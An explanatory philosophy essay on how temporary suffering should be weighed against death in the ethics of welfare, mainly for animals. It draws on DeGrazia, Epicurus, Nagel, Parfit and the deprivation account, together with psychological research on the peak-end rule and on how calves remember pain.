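# Temporary suffering and death: how to weigh them in the ethics of welfare

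## What is being compared

The ethics of welfare is the part of moral philosophy that deals with how well or badly lives go for those who live them, and how that should affect the way people treat them. One of its open problems is how to weigh temporary suffering against death. Temporary suffering is bad while it lasts, but even a painless death takes away everything that would have come later. The problem arises for humans, for instance when doctors treat a sick newborn, but much of the argument is about animals, which people kill in great numbers and cannot ask for a preference.

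This case is modeled on one in the philosopher David DeGrazia's *The Harms of Suffering, Confinement, and Death*. A dog has broken a leg. The vet can set the leg in a cast, which will leave the dog uncomfortable and frustrated for a month, or put the dog down painlessly. Hardly anyone would choose euthanasia. DeGrazia asks why anyone would bother with the cast unless the dog stood to lose something by dying.

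To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each day in the cast is worth −4 to the dog and the cast stays on for 30 days, for a total of −120. The dog then has five ordinary, pleasant years, or 1,825 days at +1 each, for a total of +1,825. If the vet puts the dog down now, there are no more days of either kind, so the total from here on is 0.

Simple addition favors the cast by 1,705 points, and the dog's good days offset its bad month 120 days after the cast comes off. This calculation is hard to defend because it relies on three assumptions that philosophers have challenged. It measures pain and pleasure on a single scale. It gives full value to a pleasant afternoon four years away, although the dog on the vet's table doesn't know the afternoon is coming. It also counts the lost days against death, although a dead dog can't miss them.

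The 0 in the example is the amount that death now adds to the dog's life, not the dog's welfare level afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, last revised 2026) gives a welfare level of zero only to a being that could have good or bad things happen to it and at the moment has neither, or has both in equal measure. A dreamless sleeper might be at zero, but a corpse has no welfare level because nothing good or bad can happen to it.

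### Well-being, at a time and over a life

The numbers stand for well-being, which means how well a life is going for the one who lives it. Something can be good without having well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, which has a kind of goodness even though nothing is good for the painting.

Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits the now-standard division into three kinds of theory to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but argues for a different classification.

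Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured an experience by its intensity and duration. The dog's figures use the same measures, with −4 as the intensity and 30 days as the duration. The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of delightful illusions. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

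Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that a being gets what it wants, whether or not it notices. On this view, the cast is bad for the dog because the dog wants to run and can't. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a being for reasons beyond pleasure or satisfied desire. A list for dogs would presumably be different and might include play, company or freedom of movement. DeGrazia illustrates how the theories can differ with a kangaroo that lives more comfortably in a zoo than it would in the wild, where it would face bad weather, disease and a shorter life. A hedonist has to conclude that the kangaroo is better off in the zoo, but someone who includes freedom on the list may disagree.

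Most philosophers who work on the question think one theory should cover every being whose life can go well or badly, but some, including Christine Korsgaard, want one account for humans and another for other animals. This disagreement matters less for the dog in the cast, because pain is bad on any of the three theories. The organization Animal Ethics observes that even people who think only preferences matter say that a being in pain forms a preference against it. The theories differ much more over what an animal loses when it dies, since a being with few desires about its future may still have many pleasures ahead of it.

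Well-being also has two time scales. Momentary well-being is how well a being is doing at a particular time. The dog's is −4 on its tenth day in the cast. Lifetime well-being is how good the whole life is for the one who lives it, and it may not be just the sum of momentary well-being. Some people think, for instance, that a life that begins badly and improves is better than one with the same total that begins well and gets worse.

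### Suffering that ends, and death

The difference between the two time scales explains how suffering can be bad for a being and still be worth going through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visit to the dentist. The patient is worse off during the drilling than she would have been at home watching television, but she is better off over her life as a whole because the filling spares her months of toothache.

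In this comparison, suffering is temporary when it ends and the being lives on. The suffering of a deer that would go hungry all winter and die before spring is not temporary in this sense, because it ends only with the deer's death and leaves no later life to weigh against it. The deer example, which comes from lecture notes on DeGrazia's chapter, also raises a puzzle about hunting, since a hunter who shoots the deer at the beginning of winter may have taken nothing from it worth having. Temporary suffering can be severe and have lasting effects. If the dog came out of its cast lame or terrified of strangers, the sum would have to count those effects as lowering the value of the 1,825 days.

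The word "death" can refer to several things. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the state of being dead, the process of dying, and the events that cause death, such as being shot with an arrow. Dying takes time and may hurt a great deal, but death, in the sense of the loss of life itself, does not hurt, and neither does being dead. Killing, by contrast, is an act for which someone is accountable.

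People easily confuse the badness of suffering with the badness of death. Someone horrified by slaughterhouse footage may be reacting to the animals' fear and pain as they die, which count as suffering, just as the month in the cast does. To judge how bad death itself is, one has to imagine dying without distress, which is why the animals in philosophers' examples so often die painlessly. Real animals frequently undergo both the pain and the loss of life.

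(What exactly a creature must lose in order to die is controversial too. Some philosophers think that a human being with very severe dementia has already ceased to exist as a person while the body lives on. In the dog's case body and mind stop at the same time, so the dispute makes no difference.)

### Badness and wrongness

How bad something is for a being is a different question from how wrong it is to do it. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood uses the example of Korva, a student who loves meat, to distinguish what is good for someone from what is morally good. He stipulates that she has strong moral reasons to stop buying meat from factory farms. But if she stops, she enjoys her meals less, drifts away from her friends and family, and damages her health through a poor diet. Continuing to eat meat is therefore better for Korva, even though giving it up is morally better.

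How bad a death is and whether anyone acted wrongly are separate questions for dogs too. A healthy dog killed by a falling tree loses the same five good years it would have lost if a neighbor had shot it, but only the neighbor would have done something wrong. A person can also leave someone worse off than she might have been without wronging her. Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, imagines writing a $200 check to an acquaintance on a whim and then tearing it up. The acquaintance misses out on $200, but tearing up the check needs no excuse. So even a proof that death is very bad for animals would not settle whether killing them is wrong. Those who believe in a right to life also think that a killing can be wrong for reasons beyond the size of the loss.

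Harman also thinks that causing an animal significant suffering is wrong unless other considerations justify it. Philosophers call such acts "pro tanto wrong". For example, a vet who hurts a dog by setting its broken leg is justified by the dog's recovery, but a teenager who twists the same leg out of boredom has no such justification.

Nearly everyone in the debate also accepts that pain is bad in itself, whereas a painless death, if it is bad at all, is bad because of what it prevents. Heathwood calls this second kind of value derivative. An anesthetic, for example, is good because it prevents pain, and a dental checkup does nothing for a person with no teeth. Death's badness is derivative according to the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for the one who dies to the extent that it makes their lifetime well-being lower than it would otherwise have been.

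### Sentient beings, persons and moral status

Some things can be damaged without having the kind of well-being that matters here. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Dogs, cows and newborn babies are sentient, but dandelions, as far as anyone knows, are not. Catia Faria argues that sentience is enough to give an animal well-being of its own, whichever theory of well-being is true.

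In philosophy, a person is a being aware of itself as existing over time. Most adult humans are persons in this sense. Most philosophers think that newborns and most animals are not, though it is unclear how much of this awareness a person must have, and DeGrazia thinks most vertebrates have some. The distinction matters because few people doubt that death usually harms a person. *Sentient Nonpersons and the Disvalue of Death* (DeGrazia, 2016) describes the contested cases as sentient individuals who are not persons, including many animals and some humans. Conclusions about whether death harms these animals will therefore have consequences for infants.

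To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake. Many people think that individual animals matter "for their own sakes, and not merely for our sakes", as *Animal Rights* (2025) puts it. Harman shows that moral status is more than the capacity to be harmed. If she puts a picnic table on her lawn and it blocks the light from a dandelion, she harms the dandelion, but this gives her no reason at all to move the table.

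Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, so that a dog's pain matters, but less than the same pain in a human. Faria rejects this for suffering, because she thinks equal amounts count equally in any species. The dog's numbers are compatible with both views, since they measure only how good or bad the days are for the dog. Someone who believes in degrees of status would decide separately how much weight a stranger should give those numbers.

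### Hurting animals and killing them

Many people believe that hurting an animal is seriously wrong but that killing one painlessly is not. In *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, Jeff McMahan describes a view he finds increasingly common among morally reflective people, which he calls "humane omnivorism". On this view, factory farming is wrong because of the suffering it inflicts, but it is all right to eat animals if farmers treat them well and kill them with little pain or terror. These animals still die young. Farmers normally kill cattle at about three years old, though cattle can live for thirty years or more, and pigs at about six months, though pigs can live for about fifteen years.

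McMahan calls the underlying assumption Suffering Is Worse, and Harman calls a closely related view the Surprising Claim. Harman is discussing animals of middling mental sophistication, such as dogs, cats, cows and pigs, and sets aside apes and fish.

Some survey evidence suggests that people do think this way. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025) reports three studies, with 472 participants, in which people judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For human victims the difference was much smaller or went the other way. The result fits the common belief, but torture implies a torturer, and people may be condemning his cruelty as much as the pain he causes. *Killing in the Name of 3R?*, a paper on animal research (the 3Rs are replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments), describes data on attitudes to killing animals as exceedingly scarce. It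 also lists signs of growing unease about even painless killing, such as complaints about zoos that kill surplus animals.

The way people treat their own pets is hard to reconcile with the belief. Harman describes a young cat that will die within a few days, without much discomfort, unless it has serious surgery. The surgery would cause a few days of considerable pain, even with painkillers, followed by a month of serious discomfort, but afterwards the cat could expect a long and happy life. She takes the surgery to be permissible, and many owners pay for such operations.

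Yet if causing an animal serious pain is wrong without a justification, only the life the cat will gain can justify the operation. If losing those years would be trivial for the cat, gaining them would be trivial too, and the kind thing would be to let it die. Animal Ethics similarly argues that if animals had no interest in living, nobody would have a reason to save an animal's life except to spare it the pain or terror of dying. Owners who choose the surgery seem to reject that view, as do people who buy cage traps for mice. A cage trap can hold a frightened mouse for hours, so if death were no loss to the mouse, a trap that killed it instantly would be kinder.

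People reason about one another in much the same way. McMahan notes that when a patient cannot consent and the only way to save her life will make her suffer, most of us think a doctor may go ahead, and perhaps must, as long as living on would benefit her more than the suffering would harm her.

An owner might pay for her cat's treatment for other reasons. She may simply want to keep the cat. If she would still pay knowing that it would go to live with a stranger once it recovered, company is not her only reason. She may also think that she owes her own cat things that nobody owes to a cow. Or she may accept that death is a great loss to the cow as well but deny that killing it is wrong, perhaps because she thinks killing is more like depriving someone of a benefit, as in tearing up a check, than like inflicting pain, as in twisting a leg. Her choice at the vet's is consistent with this last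 view, since it reveals what she thinks the cat would lose by dying but not what she thinks a farmer may do to an animal.

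## Whether death harms the one who dies

An owner who pays for her cat's surgery assumes that the cat stands to lose something by dying. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) thought that nobody loses anything by dying. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he argued that "death is nothing to us" because everything good or bad lies in sensation and the dead have no sensations. He added that we never exist at the same time as our own death. Epicurus wanted to free people from the fear of death, but his reasons apply equally to other animals.

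He left several steps unstated. The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death contains a reconstruction, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Pleasant experiences are the only things that are good in themselves for anyone, and painful experiences are the only things that are bad in themselves.
2. So only an experience can be good or bad in itself.
3. Death is not an experience.
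4. So death is neither good nor bad in itself for the one who dies.
5. Something that is not good or bad in itself can be good or bad for a being only by causing it to have things that are.
6. Death causes no experiences in the one who dies.
7. So death is neither good nor bad for that being through its effects.
8. Whatever is good or bad for a being is so either in itself or through its effects.
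9. So death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies.

Epicurus's argument assumes there is no afterlife, which most participants in the debate grant. It concerns being dead, not dying, so Epicurus can agree that the pain of dying is bad for an animal. Stephen Rosenbaum, who defends Epicurus in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, makes the same exception. The argument therefore doesn't excuse a slaughterhouse for causing terror or pain, but it implies that a cow loses nothing if a farmer kills it in its sleep.

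### Harm without bad experiences

Some philosophers doubt that only experiences are good or bad in themselves. Thomas Nagel, whose 1970 essay "Death" shaped much of the modern debate, imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but stay polite to his face. The man never finds out, but many people think the betrayal is bad for him anyway. An Epicurean can answer that he might still have found out, whereas a dead man can't find out anything. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, describes how John Martin Fischer met this objection by adding a character called White, who makes sure that the victim never learns the truth, and the betrayal still seems bad for the victim.

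Cushing, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, suspects that people who consider Nagel's example can't help picturing the man finding out that his friends have betrayed him. Cushing also suggests that the friends wrong the man without harming him. Whether Nagel or Cushing is right, the example doesn't help much with animals, since it is hard to think of a secret betrayal that would be bad for a dog.

In another objection, which works even if pleasure and pain are all that matter, Nagel rejected the premise that things can be bad for a being only by causing bad experiences. An anesthetic before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents pain, whether or not it brings her pleasure. The same drug before a joyful occasion, such as her sister's wedding, is bad for her because she misses the joy, even if she sleeps soundly and wakes without regret. Olson argues in *Why is death bad?* that death can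 be bad because the one who dies misses the rest of life, just as a peaceful sleep can be bad because the sleeper misses a party.

Epicureans reply that the sleeper still exists. Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead?*, compares a television viewer whose power goes out during a football game with one who dies halfway through it. Neither sees the end, but Pavelich thinks that only the living viewer misses anything, because a being has to exist to lose something. The dead viewer seems to have lost nothing if a loss must happen to someone at a particular time, but may have lost a great deal if having a worse life than one would otherwise have had can count as a loss.

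### The deprivation account

The deprivation account rests on this comparison between lives. *Death's Distinctive Harm* describes a consensus around the account among those who think death can be harmful. The loss is the result of a subtraction:

Loss from dying = lifetime well-being if the being had lived on − lifetime well-being as it is

If the result is positive, the death was bad for the one who died. If it is negative, the death was good for them.

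The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both results with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. In one version, she would otherwise have prospered for another 25 years and then suffered for five. To use invented numbers, suppose that a good year is worth +8 to her and a bad year −6, and that her first 25 years were all good, for a total of 200. Living on would have added 200 for the good years and subtracted 30 for the bad ones, for a lifetime total of 370. Her lifetime well-being is 170 lower (370 − 200) because she dies at 25, so her death is bad for her even though it spares her five years of suffering.

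In the other version, Hilda would have fared badly for 25 years and then well for the last five. Living on would have taken away 150 points and added 40, leaving her with lifetime well-being of 90. The subtraction now gives 90 − 200 = −110, so dying at 25 is good for Hilda, although she misses five good years.

Hilda's first 25 years appear in both totals, so they make no difference to either result. Likewise, whatever the life of the dog with the broken leg has been worth so far, treatment would add 1,705 points to it, and the dog loses those points if the vet puts it down. The comparison doesn't require hedonism, since the totals could also include satisfied desires or freedom.

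Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, points out that the deprivation account is compatible with the plausible Epicurean claim that a being's well-being can rise and fall only while it exists. Hilda's totals of 370 and 200 both include only what happens to her while she is alive. Her death is bad only because she gets the smaller total.

A common worry is that such comparisons make too many things count as harms. Fred Feldman, a leading defender of the deprivation account, imagines dying in a plane crash on his way to Europe. He supposes that his life is worth 500 if he dies on the flight and 1,100 in the nearest possible world where he survives, meaning the one most like the world where he dies. The crash is therefore worse for him by 600. Cushing objects that in another possible world he, Cushing, is an immortal philosopher-king. If falling short of a better possible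 life is a harm, then not being a philosopher-king harms him far more than death could.

Feldman's restriction to the nearest world solves this problem when we are asking how much a particular death harms the one who dies, although it can be hard to say which future is the nearest. It doesn't explain why missing out on greatness isn't also a harm. Some philosophers answer that missing a good is harmful only if there was a realistic chance of getting it, or only if it is important to have. The dog's five years would probably meet both conditions, since recovery from a broken leg is a realistic prospect and an ordinary life is important to have.

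### The timing puzzle

An infection makes a dog worse off while it is ill. If a vet puts the dog down, it is much less clear when death makes it worse off. Epicureans argue that if there is no such time, the death isn't bad for the dog at all.

The philosophers Neil Feit and Ben Bradley defend the most natural answer, that the dog is worse off during the five years it would have enjoyed. This fits the patient who sleeps through the wedding, because she is worse off while the other guests are celebrating. But she still exists during that time, whereas the dog no longer exists during those five years. Some philosophers reply that past beings are as real as present ones, so we can sensibly say that Socrates lacks joy today. Even so, a corpse has no welfare level to compare with the +1 a day the dog would have had.

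Others place the harm earlier. George Pitcher suggested that a future death can make someone worse off now if it will prevent something she now wants. This account applies more readily to a novelist halfway through a book than to a dog, whose desires may not reach very far ahead. Julian Lamont places the harm when the loss becomes certain, which may be the moment of death itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who catches the flu is worse off when she falls ill, not at the moment of infection. Nagel thought that the misfortune has no definite place in time, although the person who suffers it does.

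One can also deny that a death must be bad for someone at a particular time. On this view, which Jens Johansson named atemporalism, calling a death bad for someone means comparing two whole lives, and the comparison doesn't have to hold at any particular moment. Mozart's life was shorter than Haydn's, but it would be strange to ask on which day it was shorter. Similarly, if the vet put the dog down, its life as a whole would be worth 1,705 less, but not at any particular time.

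Bradley prefers an account that treats death like ordinary sicknesses and injuries, which are bad at particular times. But such events also have an overall value that belongs to no particular time, just as a visit to the dentist is good for the patient overall. Death is unusual because it can be bad overall without making its victim worse off at any time. Having to treat death as unusual in this way counts against atemporalism, but it seems a smaller problem than giving a corpse a welfare level.

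### The time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that the time after our death is like the time before our birth. Nobody finds the time before their birth terrible, so he concluded that the time after death isn't terrible either.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines that being dead is unpleasant, but the deprivation account doesn't assume that. A version of the argument that is harder to answer uses the account's own subtraction. Suppose Hilda had been born 25 years earlier, lived those extra years equally well, and died on the same day. Her lifetime well-being would have been 400 instead of 200. Being born late therefore deprived her of 200, more than the 170 she lost by dying early in the first version of her story. Yet hardly anyone regrets not having been born earlier to have more years of life.

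Nagel's first answer was that Hilda could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. Frozen embryos make this doubtful, since a clinic could thaw the same embryo this year or decades from now. Frederik Kaufman accepts that the same human being might have started life earlier, but he thinks she would have grown up with different memories and a different character, and so would not have been the same person in the sense that matters to us. Living longer, by contrast, adds to the life of the person who already exists. Cyr replies that many children deprived of a good education would also have had different memories and characters if they had received one, and the deprivation was still bad for them.

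Another answer appeals to the difference in how people feel about the past and the future. Anthony Brueckner and Fischer imagine a patient who wakes up in a hospital that is testing a drug. The drug gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The nurse isn't sure whether the patient took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow. Most people would hope for tomorrow. Derek Parfit had used a similar hospital case to illustrate that people would rather have pain behind them. Brueckner and Fischer conclude that death deprives us of goods that it is rational to care about, while late birth deprives us only of goods we are indifferent to.

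The example shows that people have this preference, but it doesn't prove that the preference is rational. Parfit thought we might be better off without it. The preference is also awkward to apply to animals. A dog presumably has no opinion about whether its pleasures should have come before its birth or after this week, so someone would have to hold the preference on its behalf.

Feldman prefers to accept the result and say that late birth can be bad too. This is hard to believe, as Cyr says, but it is consistent, and it works for dogs as well as people. Even if a late birth is as bad as an early death, that makes little difference to the vet, who can't change when the dog was born but can give it five more years.

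### Whether an Epicurean should put the dog down

On the deprivation account, the cast is better, since death would deprive the dog of 1,705 points. On Epicurus's view, death seems better, because the month in the cast contains 120 points of pain, which is bad for the dog, while being dead isn't bad for it at all. An owner who wanted only to avoid anything bad for her dog would therefore have it put down. She would have to do the same for a dog with a toothache, or for any animal that would ever feel pain again, however happy the rest of its life.

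Epicurus's premises don't require this, because they imply that something can be good for a being by causing pleasure, as well as bad by causing pain. The cast leads to five years of good experiences, so on balance it is good for the dog. Death is neither good nor bad for the dog, because it has no effect on the dog's experiences. An Epicurean who wants to do what is good for the dog can therefore choose the cast without admitting that death would have been bad.

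Aaron Smuts argues in "Less Good but not Bad" that death is less good for the one who dies than staying alive, but not bad. *Is Death Bad or Just Less Good?* (2012) explains that he relies mainly on the premise that an event is bad through its effects only if it leads to something bad in itself. David Hershenov likewise argues that more life can be good even though death can't be bad. Ebert goes further in *Good to Die*, arguing that death is almost always good for the one who dies, though often less good than staying alive.

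This answer justifies saving the dog, but it leaves the two sides little to disagree about. Both can say that the dog's life will go better by 1,705 points if the vet sets the leg, and that this is a reason to set it. They differ over whether to call the shortfall bad for a dog that dies. That could still matter to someone who thinks that killing a healthy cow only withholds a benefit, like tearing up the $200 check, but she would need a separate argument that killing is no worse than withholding. Cushing accepts the Epicurean view of death, but thinks that a murderer wrongs his victim, without harming him, by destroying the basis of the victim's right to determine his own life. An Epicurean who made the same argument for cows would have to say which of their rights the farmer violates.

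Pavelich takes the stricter view that being dead has no value at all for the one who dies, not even neutral value, because the dead don't exist. Being dead therefore can't be ranked above a painful life or below a pleasant one, he argues, and death can't be good or bad for any being, including an animal. On this view, relief from suffering can't justify putting the dog down, because the dog would not be there to enjoy it. But the dog's own interest can't be a reason to save its life either, since dying would be no worse for it.

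The stricter view is hardest to accept when an animal is in pain that will never end. Olson points out that if Epicurus were right, killing such a pet would be no kindness, and a person should be indifferent between dying now and dying after ten years of torture. Pavelich replies that killing a being in agony can be good in itself without being good for that being. This may explain why people approve of mercy killing, but the reasoning is hard to limit to cases of agony. If the absence of a dog's pain can make an outcome better without benefiting the dog, then five years of a dog's pleasure presumably can too, which again favors the cast.

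Frugé raises a broader problem for people who refuse to compare a shorter life with a longer one. Their choice of career affects how long they will live, and so, in ways they can't foresee, does their choice of dinner. When they think about which option would be best for them, they are comparing possible lives of different lengths. If these comparisons make no sense, most of their reasoning about their own good is mistaken, including whatever reasoning led them to accept Epicurus's view. The dog's owner makes the same kind of comparison when she weighs a month in a cast against five years of walks.

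An Epicurean could still recommend putting the dog down by adding that providing pleasure matters far less than preventing pain, or not at all. But this further claim doesn't follow from the claim that death is nothing to us.

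## How much suffering counts when it comes to an end

In the case for the cast, the dog's bad month came to −120, or 30 days at −4 each. This is the simplest way to measure suffering, multiplying its intensity by its duration. If the intensity changes, one adds up the parts, so a month with ten days at −6 and twenty at −3 also comes to −120.

The psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a series of painful daily injections to illustrate how suffering can be added up over time. If nine injections are worse than seven by just the pain of two injections, then the suffering of the whole series is the sum of the suffering from each injection. Any such sum obeys a rule they call temporal monotonicity, which says that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse overall and adding moments of pleasure makes it better.

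Multiplying intensity by duration also makes one day at −120 as bad as 120 days at −1. Someone who would much rather have four months of mild discomfort than a day of agony may find this hard to accept, but she can keep the method by scoring the agony below −120.

The calculation ignores when the pain happens, a principle philosophers call temporal neutrality. A bad day in the cast counts as −4 whether it is tomorrow or three weeks away. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) says the best argument for this principle is that a pain further in the future will be no less painful when it comes. He adds that a purely self-interested person can't safely use this argument, because someone else's pain is also no less painful than her own. This isn't a problem for a vet choosing for a dog, because she already accepts that pain can matter without being hers.

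### Pain that is already over

The best-known challenge to temporal neutrality is Parfit's hospital case, which resembles Brueckner and Fischer's but involves pain instead of pleasure. A patient wakes up in a hospital where he came for a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon, but afterwards a drug makes patients forget the last few hours. His nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would hope for the ten hours yesterday, and he thought most people would too, although this means a life with nine more hours of pain.

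We can't explain the preference for past pain over future pain by saying that there is no point in worrying about what we can't change. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon can't change that, but he would still be greatly relieved once it was over. The preference doesn't depend on forgetting the pain either. Parfit thought that even someone who remembered yesterday's pain would rather have had five hours of it, with none to come, than two hours with another hour to come.

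The patient is relieved because he prefers to have the pain behind him, even though he knows that his life contains more pain if he had the long operation. His relief doesn't show that ten hours of pain are less bad than one. Parfit contrasts him with an imaginary man called Timeless, who is as gloomy about an ordeal he had yesterday as about one he will have tomorrow. Most people would say that Timeless is making a mistake, but Parfit found it hard to explain the mistake without just repeating that the pain is over.

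People also see past suffering differently when it was someone else's. Parfit imagines living in exile and hearing that his dying mother faces months of pain. A day later he learns that she has already suffered through those months and died. He thinks he would be almost as distressed as before, even though he could look back with complete indifference on his own three days of severe pain in 1979.

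Anyone who judges how an animal's life has gone is in the position of the exile rather than the patient. Someone who adopts a dog from a cruel owner can be glad that the cruelty is over and still count it in full when she judges how good the dog's life has been. But the past cruelty doesn't affect which treatment the vet should choose, because it is part of the dog's life either way.

Evidence also suggests that people don't entirely dismiss their past pain. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 325 adults to imagine having one of two treatments for a brain disease, one with an hour of intense pain that they would remember and the other with ten hours that they would permanently forget. About 12% preferred the ten hours when the treatment lay in the future, compared with about 34% when it lay in the past.

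About two-thirds of the people who imagined a past treatment preferred one remembered hour of pain to ten forgotten hours. If past pain counted for nothing, they should have preferred the ten hours, which leave no unpleasant memories. Some may just have disliked the idea of a gap in their memory. In earlier experiments that Shardlow and colleagues describe, most adults shared Parfit's preference for ten painful events in the past over one in the future, but only if they would never remember the past events. If the memories were going to return, they had no clear preference.

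### Pain and the memory of it

Parfit thought that pain matters even if the sufferer will forget it. Someone who knows she is about to die, and then learns that her death will be painful, has more to worry about, although she will never remember the pain. The same must be true of animals. If only remembered pain counted, nothing a pig felt in its last minutes at a slaughterhouse would matter.

Memory is also an unreliable guide to how much pain there was. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but, for most of them, less so. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first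 two to repeat. Twenty-two (69%) chose the longer one.

The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by about 2.7 during the extra half minute of the long trial. If we assume for simplicity that it was 8.4 for the whole first minute and averaged 7 after that, total discomfort was 60 × 8.4 = 504 in the short trial and 504 + (30 × 7) = 714 in the long one.

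Kahneman and his co-authors think people instead judge an experience by something like the average of its worst moment and its last moment. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. Under this rule, the short trial scores 8.4 and the long one about 7, so the long one seems less bad even though it contains all the pain of the short one and more.

The details fit this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat that trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Most students wrongly remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, although on average they knew it had lasted longer. One muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the running ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

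*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the same idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half of them, the doctor let the tip of the colonoscope rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the ending less painful. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9.

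Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors had found.

The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that more pain can leave a better memory, because the two groups seem to have had about the same amount of pain. On average, the modified procedure took less than a minute longer (27.6 minutes compared with 26.8) and was slightly less painful (3.5 compared with 3.7). Multiplying average duration by average pain gives about 97 for the modified procedure and 99 for the standard one.

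Later research supports the peak-end rule but suggests limits to it. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the peak-end effect was large and stronger than the effect of duration. But the average of the whole experience predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and end did.

*No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The researchers expected people to be less satisfied with a very desirable gift if a less desirable one followed it, but they didn't find this. The peak-end effect may also fade with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the worst and last moments had less influence on people's judgments after three to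 seven weeks.

Even if the peak-end rule perfectly predicted how people remember pain, it would not establish how bad the pain was. The students relied on their memories to choose between the trials. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept a hand in the water after the first minute if offered a dry towel, and they call the choice of the longer trial a mistake. If an experience were only as bad as the memory of it, a drug that erased the memory would be as good as an anesthetic, and Parfit's patient would have no reason to mind being awake for his operation.

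Memories can still matter because they are further experiences or because they affect what people do. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as awful may skip the next one and miss the chance to catch a cancer early. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should therefore prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, objects that a patient would want to know about the extra minutes. If doctors don't tell her because that might spoil the effect, they deny her an informed choice.

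A dog can't give informed consent, so a vet would only have to consider whether a few extra minutes of mild discomfort would spare the dog more fear at later visits. But it isn't clear that animals remember pain in this way. In *Calves peak-end memory of pain*, Ede, Woodroffe and colleagues (2023) studied disbudding, in which farmers destroy a calf's horn buds with a hot iron. They disbudded 22 calves one horn at a time, in two pens with different markings. In both pens, the calf got a painkiller after four hours. It left one pen immediately afterward but stayed in the other for two more hours, so the second stay was longer but should have ended with less pain.

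When the calves were later free to move between the pens, they showed no preference. The result was the same in a trial with 22 other calves that stayed for six hours in each pen and got the painkiller early in one and late in the other. The calves' choices didn't reflect total pain either, at least as measured by how often they flicked their ears or shook or rubbed their heads.

Ede and colleagues caution that their test may have been too insensitive to detect a difference. Calves do remember something about disbudding, since a single session was enough to make those in *Calf aversion to hot-iron disbudding* avoid the pen where it had happened. Relief may complicate such tests. *Calves disbudded with local nerve block and analgesic show conditioned place aversion* points out that rats can find the end of pain rewarding, so a calf might be drawn back to a pen where it suffered and then felt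 better.

### Suffering without understanding

A dog with a broken leg may suffer more than a person with the same injury, because the person knows roughly when the cast will come off and the dog doesn't. Someone in a dentist's chair can tell herself that there are only two minutes left and that the drilling will save her from a toothache. A dog held down by a vet for an injection can't reassure itself this way, and for all it knows it is under attack.

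On the other hand, a being that doesn't know what is coming can't dread it. Parfit describes a choice between a painful treatment now and one half as painful in a year. A person might reasonably choose the worse treatment to avoid a year of dreading the milder one. Shardlow and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes accepted a more painful experience immediately to avoid waiting for a less painful one. A dog doesn't spend the week before its surgery worrying about the operation or about who will look after its puppies if something goes wrong.

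McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, accepts that knowing what is causing a pain, and whether it will get better or worse, can make the pain easier or harder to bear. When pain is brief and leads to recovery, understanding probably helps, so an animal is likely to suffer more than a person would. When the outlook is bad, understanding may make the pain harder to bear. The dog is going to recover, so its ignorance probably makes the month in the cast harder.

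Animals may be capable of some anticipation. A dog that trembles at the vet's door seems to expect something bad, though the calves' avoidance of a pen doesn't prove that they dreaded it. *Analgesia for Sheep in Commercial Production* also describes a study in which calves tolerated an unpleasant local anesthetic for the pain relief that followed. This suggests that animals can learn to connect a brief discomfort with later relief, but not that a calf having its first injection knows relief will follow.

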